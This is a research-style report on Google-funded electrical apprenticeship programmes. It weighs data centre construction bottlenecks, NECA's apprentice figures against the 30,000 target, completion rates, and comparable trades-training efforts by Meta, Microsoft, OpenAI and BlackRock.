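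For most delayed projects, power and equipment seem to matter more than labour. Foley & Lardner surveyed more than 100 industry executives and experts for its *2026 Data Center Development Report* (2026). Among them, 53% of developers named permits as an obstacle, 65% of providers named supply chains and 50% of operators named construction costs. All three groups expected energy to be the greatest obstacle until 2030. Gordon Dolven, who directs data centre research at the property firm CBRE, told Construction Owners that power and electrical equipment were still the main cause of construction delays.

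The waiting times for equipment and grid connections help explain why.

| What a project needs | Typical wait | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid connection in some large cities | 7–10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Large transformers | 3–4 years | Porat and colleagues |
| Gas turbines | Several years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 40–60 weeks or more | Construction Dive |

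A newly trained electrician takes about as long as a transformer, but a developer can hire an experienced one from another state within weeks.

The grid is probably the slowest to improve. Power to data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and US grid capacity by only 2%, according to an insurance broker's analysis reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). The consultancy ICF expects the PJM and Texas grids to have no spare capacity for growth after 2027, according to *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (Howland, 2026). Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by building their own gas plants, but they then have to wait for turbines and pipelines.

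Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Developers cancelled 25 projects in 2025, up from six in 2024, by an analyst's count in Construction Dive. The research firm Data Center Watch found as much opposition in the first three months of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition mostly stops projects that exist only on paper. It can also delay serious ones. They now expect an Oracle campus in New Mexico to open in 2029 instead of 2027, after trouble with air permits, a gas pipeline and local objections, and do not cite a lack of electricians as a cause.

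Researchers disagree about how common delays are. Latitude Media reported in February that Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the large data centres due in 2026 to be late. Sightline found that only 5 GW of at least 16 GW planned worldwide was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that two of the largest technology companies were building more than 5 GW in the United States, and that Sightline's list includes speculative announcements of sites that were never going to open in 2026. Their forecast for sites that the big technology companies build themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months.

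SemiAnalysis sells forecasts, so it has a reason to disparage rival ones, but its objection to counting announcements is sound. That objection doesn't rule out shorter delays at real sites. The analytics firm SynMax used satellite images to find signs of possible delay at 40% of sites, including major projects more than three months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved denied the delays. Most likely, serious projects often run a few months late but are rarely abandoned.

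Labour shortages probably contribute to many of these shorter delays. Construction Executive's *Power, People, Parts* reported that in a 2026 survey of the whole construction industry, 42% of respondents said a shortage of their own or their subcontractors' workers had delayed projects. Brennan Church, who directs engineering and construction at the data centre developer Hut 8, told Construction Dive that plans usually break down on "power, permitting or labor, and sometimes all three."

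These causes combined at a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius. The developer promised the first 50 megawatts in four months. Late deliveries extended that to six, and then fitting the electrical, cooling and plumbing systems took much longer than putting up the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast. They don't say whether the site was short of electricians, but it fell behind at the stage where electricians do most of their work.

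Equipment shortages can also waste electricians' time. Church said that few contractors want to bring in a large crew that then waits for power, so they favour sites that already have it. Easing the transformer shortage could temporarily worsen the shortage of electricians, because if several delayed shipments arrive in one region at about the same time, every site there will need electricians at once.

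Developers have more ways around a labour shortage than around a missing grid connection. They can pay more, house workers on site or order factory-assembled systems. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that prefabrication greatly reduces the skilled labour needed on site, and that companies that paid inflated wages in Abilene are turning to it for their next projects. CSIS points out that labour is a small part of a data centre's cost, while an idle building can tie up hundreds of millions of dollars, so these measures are usually worth paying for. A shortage of electricians is more likely to raise a data centre's cost and delay it by a few months than to stop it.

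### What happens when the building slows?

A typical data centre employs about 1,600 to 1,700 people during construction, according to IRMI. Once open, it usually needs dozens or the low hundreds, only some of them electricians. Electricians therefore depend on new projects for work, with some refitting in between. Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips last about five years, and CSIS expects owners to replace and rearrange equipment far more often than in older data centres. If new racks draw more power than the ones they replace, electricians will have to upgrade the wiring.

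Most electrical work has nothing to do with AI. In January 2025, an IBEW official told The Electrical Worker that projects worth $1 billion or more would make up only one-seventh of a $3.5 trillion electrical construction industry over the next decade. These projects include chip factories and airports, so the share for data centres was smaller still. One-seventh is $500 billion, the same value the newspaper gave for about 200 projects already under way or nearly ready to start, so the estimate may leave out most of what companies have announced since. Even if these projects' share doubled, about 70% of the work would be elsewhere, in homes, offices, factories and maintenance.

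That gives electricians other work if AI construction slows. If it stopped completely, the 9,000 to 21,000 who work on data centres would need other jobs, but they would fill less than a third of the openings for electricians in a normal year. A slowdown would do more harm in places such as Abilene, where one campus dominates the local market, and to apprentices, who lose hours towards their qualification when a contractor lays them off. It would also do more harm if other construction fell at the same time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls construction highly cyclical, although it expects population and economic growth to keep raising employment over the long run.

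In autumn 2026, investors began to worry about such a slowdown. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) reported concerns about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

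Forecasts of data centre construction haven't yet fallen with share prices. Goldman Sachs published its forecast of growth through 2028 nearly three weeks after the sell-off, though it warned that new policies after the elections could slow that growth. Google announced its Georgia campus in December. Projects that have started are also less likely to be cancelled, because their owners have paid deposits on equipment and would lose money by stopping. A lasting fall in investment would first affect projects planned for 2028 and later, when many of the apprentices starting now will be looking for the last few thousand hours of work they need to qualify.

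## What has the programme achieved so far?

The only national result published so far came in June 2026, when NECA, the contractors' association, announced in a single sentence "significant apprentice growth", with 1,533 more apprentices in 2025 than in 2024. It didn't say whether that counts people who started in 2025 or everyone in training, or how many of them got their place because of Google's funding. Either way, growth at this rate probably won't produce 30,000 extra apprentices by 2030.

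The other partners have published even less. Google says on its Missouri page that the grant is helping "thousands of apprentices" get hands-on experience and find jobs, but it names only one, Rashad, and gives no count. The IBEW wrote in June 2026 only about what the money would do. NECA's chief executive, Long (2025), listed the grant itself among the year's achievements in *Celebrating 2025 and Powering Forward Into Our 125th Anniversary*. He put it at $12.7 million, which matches none of the other published totals. NECA, etA and Google don't appear to have published a new figure since June.

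It's also too early to count new electricians, because apprentices who started after the announcement won't normally finish before 2029.

### New apprentices or all apprentices?

The size of the union system helps with interpreting the 1,533. NECA's *From Grid to Greatness* (2025), its annual report for 2024, gives these figures for the programmes it runs with the IBEW:

| Type of apprentice | In training | Started in 2023 | Graduated in 2023 |
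| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside (wiring in buildings) | 42,535 | 12,411 | 7,350 |
| Outside (power lines) | 6,463 | 2,162 | 1,236 |
| Low-voltage installers | 1,906 | About 600 | About 700 |
| Residential | 422 | About 100 | About 200 |
| Total | 51,326 | About 15,270 | About 9,490 |

If the 1,533 are extra starters, the yearly intake grew by about 10%. That would be a good result, since IEC's count of people starting electrical apprenticeships nationally rose by 5% in 2024, from 44,793 to 46,921. If the 1,533 are extra people in training, the system grew by only 3%, while total national enrolment in electrical apprenticeships grew by 9% the year before.

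The number more likely refers to total enrolment. NECA wrote of additional "apprentices" without calling them new, and the number is close to what the 2023 figures would produce. About 5,790 more people started that year than graduated. If some 4,250 others quit, enrolment would have risen by about 1,530. Those 4,250 would equal 28% of the year's intake, close to the roughly one-third of inside apprentices who never finish. The union system could therefore have grown by this much without any grant.

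IEC's estimate of 53,700 apprentices in NECA's programmes in 2025 adds only weak support for this reading. It is close to the 52,000 that the IBEW counted in January 2025 plus 1,533, but it may be out of date. IEC's figure for new NECA apprentices in 2025, 15,273, is exactly the total of 2023 starters in NECA's annual report, so its enrolment figure may also come from an earlier year.

### How does 1,533 compare with the target?

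If NECA did mean new starters, and the centres keep taking 1,533 more people a year than they did in 2024, the programme will have added 7,665 apprentices after five years, about a quarter of Google's 30,000. If the extra intake instead grows by another 1,533 each year, the five-year total will be 22,995 (1,533 + 3,066 + 4,599 + 6,132 + 7,665), still about 7,000 short of 30,000.

To reach 30,000 in five years, the extra intake would have to average 6,000 a year. If it grew steadily from nothing, it would have to rise by 2,000 each year and reach 10,000 in the fifth. With an intake of about 15,000 already to place, contractors would then need to find first-year jobs for some 25,000 people that year.

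If NECA meant total enrolment, neither sum applies. Enrolment rises when more people start, when fewer quit, or when apprentices take longer to finish. A centre that moves from a five-year apprenticeship to the four-year version and keeps the same intake will have fewer people in training at any time, although it will produce just as many electricians. Enrolment could therefore stay flat even if the programme is succeeding.

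Neither reading shows how many of the apprentices the programme added. If etA's forecast already included 1,533 more apprentices in 2025, the programme had added none by the end of that year.

### Was growth faster before the grant?

The Electrical Worker reported in January 2025 that the IBEW's inside apprenticeship had grown 44% in four years, from about 36,000 people in 2020 to more than 52,000. That growth of about 4,000 people a year came before Google's announcement. By comparison, 1,533 looks like a sharp slowdown.

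However, the two figures in that comparison may not measure the same thing. NECA counted only 42,535 inside apprentices in its 2024 report. Adding line workers, low-voltage installers and residential apprentices brings the total to 51,326, close to the union's 52,000. The union newspaper probably used the total for all four programmes and called it "inside". The two organisations may also have counted several months apart, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 9,000.

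If the 36,000 in 2020 were inside apprentices only, that programme grew by about 6,500 in four years, or roughly 1,600 a year, and the 1,533 added in 2025 continued that trend. If the 36,000 covered all four programmes, growth slowed sharply. Neither case shows enrolment growth speeding up after the grant, assuming the 1,533 refers to enrolment. If it refers to new starters, it can't be compared with the enrolment trend.

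National figures don't show whether Google's funding has had an effect. IEC's chart shows electrician apprentices rising from 94,945 in 2020 to 124,373 in 2024 and 135,340 in 2025, but IEC got the 2025 figure by assuming that the previous year's 8.8% growth would repeat. Its actual data, up to 23 September 2025, showed 125,222. Its figure of 49,150 new apprentices for 2025 is a similar projection. Both projections extend earlier trends, so they would be the same if Google had never made a grant.

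Comparing editions of the IEC study is also risky. An earlier edition put the number of electrician apprentices in 2023 at 95,216, according to IEC, while the 2026 edition gives 114,295 for the same year. Comparing the old 2023 figure with the new 2025 figure would show an increase of 40,000, nearly half of it due to the change in counting.

### Other reasons for the growth

Even if the intake did rise in 2025, Google's money had little time to affect it. Google announced the grant a third of the way through the year, so a centre like Local 26's, which usually sends out offers from August, would have had to add places within a few months. Google and etA announced the programmes for Indiana, South Carolina and Texas even later, between September and November. Any effect is more likely to appear in the 2026 and 2027 intakes.

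The union and the contractors were already recruiting hard. The IBEW relaunched its recruitment website in August 2024, before a national advertising campaign during NFL broadcasts. The site was soon bringing in thousands of contacts a month. A joint IBEW and NECA committee gave local unions more than $400,000 from January 2024 for career fairs, advertising and sign-on bonuses, and the locals more than doubled that with their own money. etA's interim credential reached 101 high schools and 572 students in 2024, up 45% in a year.

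Demand for electrical work probably matters more than any of this, and it varies by region. In 2024, hours worked rose by more than 12% in one of NECA's Midwestern districts, where contractors were preparing for Microsoft and Meta data centres. In the district that includes Puget Sound, hours fell by 3% in the first half of the year.

Apprenticeships grew in other trades too. NABTU, the alliance of North America's building trades unions, reported a record of more than 88,000 new apprentices in 2025, which it credited to union-negotiated training funds and to federal policy on infrastructure and energy. Google's large grant for plumbers, pipefitters and sheet metal workers came in June 2026, so it can't have contributed to that record.

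Non-union programmes got none of the etA money, so they provide a rough comparison. IEC's own programmes grew from 17,335 apprentices in 2023 to 21,605 in 2025, or about 2,100 a year. That is more than the 1,533 that NECA reported, though IEC's system is less than half the size. Sherwood told Congress that the number of apprentices in non-union construction programmes rose by more than 60% between 2020 and 2025, against roughly 20% in joint union programmes. IEC chose the comparison, but the figures come from Labor Department data. They show that electrical apprenticeships can grow quickly without Google's money, but the grant may still have had an effect, since union programmes might have grown even more slowly without it.

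Union growth seems to have sped up in 2026. Cooper (2026) wrote in *Making History* that the IBEW had organised about 30,000 new members by July, compared with more than 24,000 in all of 2025. He credited organising and the demand for electricians. New members include experienced workers who join from non-union firms, so this isn't a count of apprentices. But if NECA reports a much larger rise in apprentices for 2026, the same demand could explain a good part of it.

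### How many apprentices will finish?

If a third of inside apprentices drop out, 30,000 starters would produce about 20,000 electricians. A rough check using NECA's annual report gives a slightly lower figure of about 17,800, because in 2023 its inside programmes had 59 graduates for every 100 people who started.

The 59% isn't a true completion rate, because most of the 2023 graduates had started four or five years earlier. If intakes were smaller then, the real rate would be higher, closer to two-thirds. A proper calculation follows one group from start to finish. The California Division of Apprenticeship Standards' *DAS Data Insights* (2025) describes such a method, starting with all the apprentices who were due to finish in a given year. NECA doesn't publish its totals in that form.

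Union and non-union programmes are harder to compare, but the ratio of apprentices to new starters gives some idea. If every year's intake were the same size and nobody left early, a four-year programme would have four apprentices for each new starter, and a five-year programme would have five.

| Programmes | In training | New in a year | In training per new apprentice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
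| NECA, inside only | 42,535 | 12,411 | 3.4 |
| IEC's own | 21,605 | 8,342 | 2.6 |
| All non-union, including IEC | 67,670 | 32,439 | 2.1 |

A low ratio can mean that people leave early or that the programme is growing, since recent starters then outnumber earlier ones. IEC's programme lasts four years and has been growing by about 12% a year. With that growth and no dropouts, its ratio would be about 3.4, so a fair number of its apprentices must leave. Relative to course length, though, IEC doesn't look much worse than the union programmes, many of which last five years.

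The ratio for all non-union programmes is much lower. For growth alone to bring a four-year programme's ratio down to 2.1, the intake would have to rise by about 75% every year, and the national figures show no growth close to that. Either many non-union apprentices leave in the first year or two, or the two counts cover different sets of people. The second explanation is quite possible because IEC estimated both counts. Still, the figures suggest a union place is more likely to produce an electrician than the average non-union one, which is a point in favour of Google's choice of partner.

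Dropout rates should affect how etA spends the money. Among 30,000 starters, raising the completion rate by five percentage points would produce 1,500 more electricians. To get the same number through recruitment at the present completion rate, the centres would have to find and employ another 2,250 apprentices. NECA, etA and Google have set no public target for completion.

### Has the AI training helped?

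NECA hasn't said how many apprentices have taken AI Essentials, and the 70,000 in its announcement is only a planned number. A count should be possible, because Google publishes one for its Career Certificates, which cover office and computing fields such as data analytics and IT support. It reports that more than 250,000 Americans have graduated from them.

Such a count would only show that apprentices had finished the course. To find out whether the course helped them as electricians, etA would need to compare their exam results, completion rates or work on site with those of similar apprentices who hadn't taken it. Neither etA nor Google has reported such a comparison.

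It is easier to see how AI study tools could help, because they cover the material apprentices must learn. IEC uses an AI tutor that adapts lessons for people who struggle with reading and translates them into more than 200 languages. IEC also has apprentices practise complex skills in simulations before they try them on site. Sherwood said such technology improves learning, but she gave no test scores or completion rates. The claim is plausible, since an apprentice who can bend conduit well may still fail a written test on the electrical code. etA could test it by introducing its own tools at some centres a year before others and comparing how many first-year apprentices passed and stayed.

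The leadership training for foremen also needs a baseline. NECA launched its own course for new foremen in autumn 2023 and had trained more than 730 of them by 2024, before Google provided any funding. A future total of several hundred foremen would therefore reveal little about the effect of Google's money unless NECA also reported how many it would have trained anyway.

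## Why do Google and other AI companies fund trades training, and what do critics say?

Google pays for electrical training mainly because it needs electricians to build its data centres. The grants also support its relationship with the building unions, which have become some of the most vocal defenders of data centres. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have similar reasons, but their programmes range from free online AI courses to a month of paid training with a guaranteed job. Critics object to who receives the training, to data centres drawing workers away from other jobs, and to the other expenses companies might avoid by funding training, though few oppose the training itself.

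### What Google gains

Google usually presents the grants as good for the country and for the people it helps train. Ruth Porat, the president of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said in a statement carried by ConstructionOwners that the infrastructure needed to keep America ahead in AI was creating thousands of skilled jobs. Google has also been open about its own need for electricians, as ITPro's *Google is worried about AI power failures* reported.

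Much of Alphabet's planned spending depends on that construction. In July the company expected to spend $195–205 billion on capital projects in 2026 and more in 2027, according to S&P Global (2026). About 40% of the 2026 total, or $80 billion, was for data centres and networking equipment, and the rest was for servers. Rijo (2026) reported that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter. The two etA grants total about $36 million, which Alphabet spends every hour and a half at that rate.

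TechRadar used a similar comparison to argue that Google's training money is too small to achieve much. But because the grants are so small, the training would need to save Google only a little to pay for itself. According to Fortune, the IBEW estimates that electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data centre, a share that presumably includes equipment as well as wages. Even if only a quarter of Alphabet's $80 billion goes on electrical work, a 0.2% saving on that work in one year would cover both grants.

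Google wouldn't get all of that benefit, because an electrician trained with its money can work for anyone, including Microsoft or a house builder. This is the usual reason companies train fewer people than they would like to hire. Google reduces the problem by directing money to places where it expects to need workers. Half of the first grant was for training centres that Google had prioritised, and it announced many of its state programmes alongside new data centres.

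The relationship with the IBEW also helps Google plan, because the two identify upcoming projects together. Other developers want to plan ahead too. Tony Qorri, who oversees construction at the data centre company DataBank, described long-range workforce planning as central to his job, according to *AI companies are recruiting electricians and carpenters by the thousands* (Tolomia, 2026), which summarises a New York Times report.

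Funding the training probably also helps Google politically. Google told the Associated Press that most of the labour on its data centres is unionised (Levy, 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*). Levy found that union representatives are sometimes the only people who speak for a project at a packed council meeting. Building unions have also worked against a moratorium on data centres in Maine, stricter standards in Illinois and an end to Virginia's sales tax exemption. A union electrician who lives nearby is probably a more persuasive advocate than a Google executive. But union support can make local disputes worse. In Joliet, Illinois, a resident complained to the council that union members had bullied people on their way into the meeting.

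The unions would probably defend the industry without Google's grants, because they have a much larger interest in the work itself. Union officials estimate that data centres provide at least half of the hours that members of IBEW Local 26 work in the Washington area, and at least 40% for the building trades in central Ohio. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that companies would still build data centres if his union refused to take part.

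OpenAI's agreement with NABTU, the alliance of building trades unions, is more explicit about politics. According to NABTU (2026), the two will cooperate on training, "policy development" and "project entitlement" (permission to build). Google's announcement of its $50 million for the trades contains no such terms. But on the page for its *Our AI Works Initiative*, Google links its workforce programmes to building the trust "that gets people excited about AI".

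### Google's other money for the trades

If etA receives roughly $20 million of the $50 million that Google.org committed in June 2026, about $30 million is left for three other organisations. Johnson set out what each would do:

- TradesFutures, a nonprofit that NABTU and its industry partners created, will place more people from pre-apprenticeship courses into registered apprenticeships. It will also use AI tools to improve placement.
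- The International Training Fund of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union will write a five-year plan for expanding training in plumbing, heating, cooling and refrigeration.
- The sheet metal workers' International Training Institute will update its courses and its support for apprentices, and will add AI tools.

The TradesFutures money could most directly affect the number of apprentices, because it helps people who have already shown interest and need a place. The TradesFutures network had more than 270 pre-apprenticeship programmes in 34 states in March. A five-year plan for pipefitters may be useful, but someone has to pay to carry it out before anyone is trained.

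Tolomia reported a new target for the electricians' part of the commitment, which is to raise the yearly apprenticeship intake from 19,500 to 30,000 over three years. This differs from the 2025 target of 30,000 new apprentices over five years. If the intake rises in equal steps, 21,000 more apprentices will start over the three years than if it stayed at 19,500 (3,500 + 7,000 + 10,500). That would be much faster growth than NECA reported for 2025. The starting figure of 19,500 is also well above the roughly 15,270 people who began NECA and IBEW programmes in 2023, which could reflect recent growth or a different way of counting. Tolomia's account contains at least one error, that the whole $50 million is going to the IBEW and its contractors, so the target needs confirmation from Google or etA.

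Google has also given $10 million to the Manufacturing Institute, which trains factory workers. Google's *New AI training for 40,000 manufacturing workers* describes two new AI courses, one of them for technicians, and free access to a Google certificate in AI. The grant comes to $250 a worker, and most of the workers will learn to use AI rather than enter a new trade. A smaller part of the programme could add technicians by expanding an apprenticeship network for maintenance technicians, which already had 46 local hubs and will open chapters in at least 15 more regions.

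In July 2026 Google joined BlackRock, Carhartt and Ford in the Alliance for America's Skilled Trades. Senior executives of the four companies wrote in an opinion article (Farley, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026, *Alliance for America's Skilled Trades*) that they want to interest more young people and career changers in the trades, share what has worked in their own programmes, and recruit other companies. The article announces no joint training budget. It mentions 30 states, where Google says the founders had already committed to their own programmes.

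The most useful part of the alliance may be a Skilled Trades Report, which the companies will fund with two research organisations, the Burning Glass Institute and Jobs for the Future. Farley and colleagues say the report will measure gaps and track progress. If it includes apprentice intakes and completion rates for each programme, it could provide some of the missing evidence on Google's grants. It could also correct the alliance's own figures, since Farley and colleagues repeat the 2023 estimate of 130,000 additional electrical workers.

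Google's plan for veterans and military families, announced in September, aims to help 25,000 people enter the trades. There are plenty of candidates, since more than 200,000 people leave the armed forces each year, according to Google's *Expanding economic opportunities for everyone*. But in a post quoted in *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026), Tim Chadwick, who manages data centre operations for Google in Ohio and Indiana, gave the senior jobs of master electrician, lead pipefitter and project manager as examples of the openings. A veteran who did electrical work in the forces might qualify for such a job fairly soon, while a newcomer would need an apprenticeship and several more years.

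### What the other companies pay for

Meta spends far more on each person than Google does. In June 2026 it launched a training programme with $115 million for the first year, which Meta's *America's Workforce Academy* (2026) called the largest private commitment to the trades with a job guarantee in American history. Meta pays for tuition, housing and a daily allowance, according to Fortune (2026), and graduates go to work for its contractors. The first intake is about 5,000 people, so Meta is spending about $23,000 on each, compared with less than $800 for each extra apprentice under Google's grants to Indiana and Iowa.

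Meta and Google fund different kinds of training. Meta's course, *America's Workforce Academy*, lasts about a month. According to its recruitment page, it offers training either in basic construction skills or as a fibre technician, who installs the cables that carry data. Graduates can start on a site straight away, but they can't work unsupervised as electricians. Google contributes a small amount to full apprenticeships that contractors mostly pay for.

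Sean McGarvey, NABTU's president, called Meta's programme "a brilliant public relations move" and said that comparing it with a four-year apprenticeship was "apples and oranges". He is right about the level of skill, although his unions also compete with Meta's training partner, the non-union contractors' association ABC. A month-long course can still be useful if it gets people into the industry and some of them go on to an apprenticeship, but Meta hasn't yet shown how many will.

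McGarvey soon took a warmer view of Meta. Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* (2026) reported that NABTU signed a national agreement with the company on 12 August. Local unions will adapt their training to data centres, including high-voltage systems and cooling, and Meta promises a long-term partnership. McGarvey also praised Meta's new $1 billion fund for the communities around its data centres.

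In Microsoft's Fox Business article, an executive recalled that the company's data centre builders had named a shortage of electricians as their biggest obstacle, when the executive had expected to hear about permits or power. Some electricians on Microsoft's sites commuted as far as 75 miles, and others had moved temporarily from across the country.

Microsoft's main programme for the trades teaches people to use AI. In *Putting AI to work with the building trades* (2026), Microsoft announced free courses for instructors, apprentices and qualified workers, after more than 1,500 union instructors had taken part in earlier training. The courses are designed for construction workers, unlike Google's AI Essentials, which uses office exercises. Microsoft suggests using AI to translate instructions on site or find the right safety checklist. It will also tell people in pre-apprenticeship programmes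 about careers in data centre construction, which might bring in some newcomers, but most of the effort goes into teaching new skills to people already in the trades.

OpenAI has promised much less money, giving NABTU's training and recruitment programme $1.5 million over five years, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). That is $300,000 a year, while NABTU's unions and their contractors spend more than $2.5 billion a year on training. OpenAI also planned to work with community colleges and trade schools near its sites, starting in 2026 in places such as Abilene, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI* reported.

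The grant is small compared with the number of workers OpenAI says it needs. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that reaching 10 GW of computing by 2030 would take 20% more tradespeople than exist today. This is hard to believe, because 20% of electricians alone would be more than 160,000 people, while at CSIS's rates, building 10 GW of data centres and 10 GW of new generation would take 110,000 person-years, or about 22,000 people in all trades working for five years.

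OpenAI's building contracts may help apprentices more than its grant, because they provide paid hours of work. Its campus in Saline Township, Michigan, is being built under a union agreement and should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices, according to NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have a comparable programme. Axios listed Anthropic's $150 million fellowship alongside Google's and Meta's training programmes, but the fellowship places 1,000 early-career professionals in nonprofits and doesn't train electricians.

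BlackRock invests in data centres, though it isn't an AI company, and its foundation has committed $100 million to the trades. BlackRock's *Powering the next generation of American workers* lists both etA and the Dallas chapter of the non-union IEC among the partners. The money also helps people finish their training and get licensed.

| Funder | Money | People it is meant to reach | Main partners | Does it add tradespeople? |
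| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, two etA grants | About $36 million | First grant: 100,000 workers and 30,000 apprentices | etA | Yes, if contractors hire more apprentices |
| Google, other trades | About $30 million | Part of the 300,000 in the June 2026 pledge | TradesFutures and two union training bodies | Some |
| Google, manufacturing | $10 million | 40,000 | Manufacturing Institute | A few; mostly AI skills |
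| Meta | $115 million in the first year | About 5,000 at first | ABC and the property firm CBRE | Yes, at entry level |
| Microsoft | Not given | Instructors, apprentices and qualified workers | NABTU | Few; mostly AI skills |
| OpenAI | $1.5 million over five years | No number given | NABTU | Possibly a few |
| Anthropic | $150 million | 1,000 | Nonprofits | No |
| BlackRock | $100 million | Trades workers, starting in Texas | etA, IEC of Dallas and a technical college | Probably |

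ConstructionOwners' *Meta and Google Commit Hundreds of Millions to Train America's Next Generation* (2026) contrasted Meta, which builds new training, with Google, which funds existing organisations. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because ABC teaches Meta's construction course through its existing centres. The length of the training matters more to the supply of electricians than this difference does.

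### What the government does

Federal targets are much larger than Google's. In April 2025, a week before Google announced its first grant, President Trump ordered his departments to plan for more than one million new active apprentices across all occupations. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan listed electricians among the workers that AI infrastructure needs and called for federal agencies to identify priority occupations, develop national skill standards with employers and expand registered apprenticeships. Google had proposed similar ideas in its policy paper, although many employers and unions had wanted them for years.

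In June 2025 the Labor Department awarded nearly $84 million to states and territories to expand apprenticeships, a modest sum for a target of that size. That is more than twice what Google has given etA, but it had to cover every occupation, and it equals about 3% of what the building unions and their contractors spend in a year. Federal apprenticeship rules probably matter more to the electrical trade than federal grants do.

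Google and Microsoft both want more government support for trades training. On Google's behalf, Wall endorsed the American Apprenticeship Act, which would help states pay apprentices' tuition and similar costs. This would help most in non-union programmes, which often charge for classes. Microsoft asked the administration to open existing education funds and tax incentives to apprenticeships and community colleges. It also wanted schools to bring back the workshop classes that many dropped from the 1990s onward.

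Other federal policies reduce the number of construction workers. Axios reported that the shortage of tradespeople widened after the Trump administration changed immigration policy. It cited the National Bureau of Economic Research as saying that construction had lost more from the changes than any other sector. Licensed electricians may be less affected than labourers or roofers, but a site that lacks labourers will also fall behind, and new apprentices can't make up for such losses quickly.

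### Should companies pay through wages or taxes instead?

Economists usually expect higher wages to end a labour shortage. On that view, Google could let its contractors raise pay until enough people chose the trade, and a training grant would be a way to avoid that cost. Pay has already risen somewhat. Tolomia cites an analysis by the job site Indeed, which found that hourly installation and maintenance workers in data centres earn about 42% more than people in comparable jobs elsewhere. The figure covers more than electricians, and long hours or difficult sites may explain part of it, but it isn't evidence that the industry is using grants to keep pay low.

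Higher wages alone also don't create places in training centres. Contractors' hourly training contributions help fund those places, so a client like Google already pays indirectly whenever it builds with union labour, but the amount is small. At Local 26's rate of 91 cents an hour, and with CSIS's estimate of 1.8 million electrician-hours for a 1 GW data centre, one such site would raise about $1.6 million. Google's two grants equal the contributions from about 22 such sites.

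The case for taxing data centres more is harder to answer, because a legislature could spend the revenue on any school or trade, including in places where Google has no plans, whereas Google decides where its own money goes. Virginia exempts data centres from sales tax, and unions have helped to oppose a proposal to end the exemption. Google can fairly reply that governments might not spend any of the revenue on apprenticeships, but its grants are far too small to be a deciding reason for or against the tax.

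### Why only union programmes?

Under a third of American electricians belong to a union, and half of all electrical apprentices are in non-union programmes, by IEC's count. Michael Bellaman, who runs ABC, argued when he joined Meta's programme that the industry needs an "all-of-the-above approach". He wasn't criticising Google, but its etA grants don't fit that description, because apprentices at non-union firms get nothing from them.

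Google's best defence is that it funds training for the people who build its data centres. The union share of workers is probably higher on those projects than in the rest of the industry, though nobody knows by how much. The Associated General Contractors of America, an employers' group, told Levy that data centre labour probably resembles commercial construction, which is about one-third union. According to its own survey, the pipefitters' union has members on more than 90% of data centre projects. Both claims could be true, because a project with a few union pipefitters counts towards the 90% even if most of its workers aren't in a union.

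Union programmes also seem to keep a larger share of their apprentices. About two-thirds of etA's inside apprentices finish, compared with about 45% of apprentices in registered programmes of all kinds, a figure Tolomia attributes to the research firm Mathematica. etA also offers one national curriculum, which makes it easier to fund than dozens of separate chapters. These are good reasons to start with etA, but they don't explain why Google has left non-union electrical programmes out of both grants when BlackRock supported both kinds in Texas.

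### Do data centres take electricians from other work?

Electricians working on data centres aren't available to wire houses, schools or hospitals. Workers in Dallas and Northern Virginia have left their employers for signing bonuses and larger travel allowances, according to Tolomia. Marty Schager of the staffing firm Aerotek said this was creating "a labor tension that is really delicate". Qorri said he sometimes has to persuade contractors to turn down competing work and stay committed to DataBank's projects. Customers with smaller budgets, like the Abilene builder whose houses now take two months longer, are likely to lose this competition for electricians.

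The effect is mostly local, since data centres use only a few per cent of the country's electricians. Electricians also gain, because better job offers give them a share of the boom. *Google and Ford bet on the trades as AI eats desk jobs* (Stan, 2026) makes the broader complaint that the companies now promoting the trades are also draining them.

Training is a reasonable but slow answer to this objection. Unions are using the boom to rebuild. A union official told Levy that a boilermakers' branch in southwestern Pennsylvania, which recruited no apprentices for four years as power plants closed, is now assembling a class of more than 200. If Google's grants bring in extra apprentices, some will eventually wire homes and small businesses, particularly if AI construction slows. But apprentices who qualify in 2031 won't do much to help homeowners who can't find an electrician in 2026.

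### Is training a substitute for dealing with power bills?

Many people who live near planned data centres worry more about electricity prices than about jobs. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, told Levy that she has struggled to win her party's support for a bill to regulate data centres because it competes with a union-backed bill that she considers weaker. She said that unions "don't want to promote anything that would impede data center development". Her complaint is about the unions' alliance with the industry, not specifically Google's grants, but it supports the suspicion that promises of work and training help politicians avoid harder questions about power and water.

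Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, thinks communities should bargain with the companies for changes to a project or money for local schools, because they won't get them without asking. That may work for a town with something to offer, such as land or planning permission. A household elsewhere on the same grid has no such leverage, even though its electricity bill may rise too.

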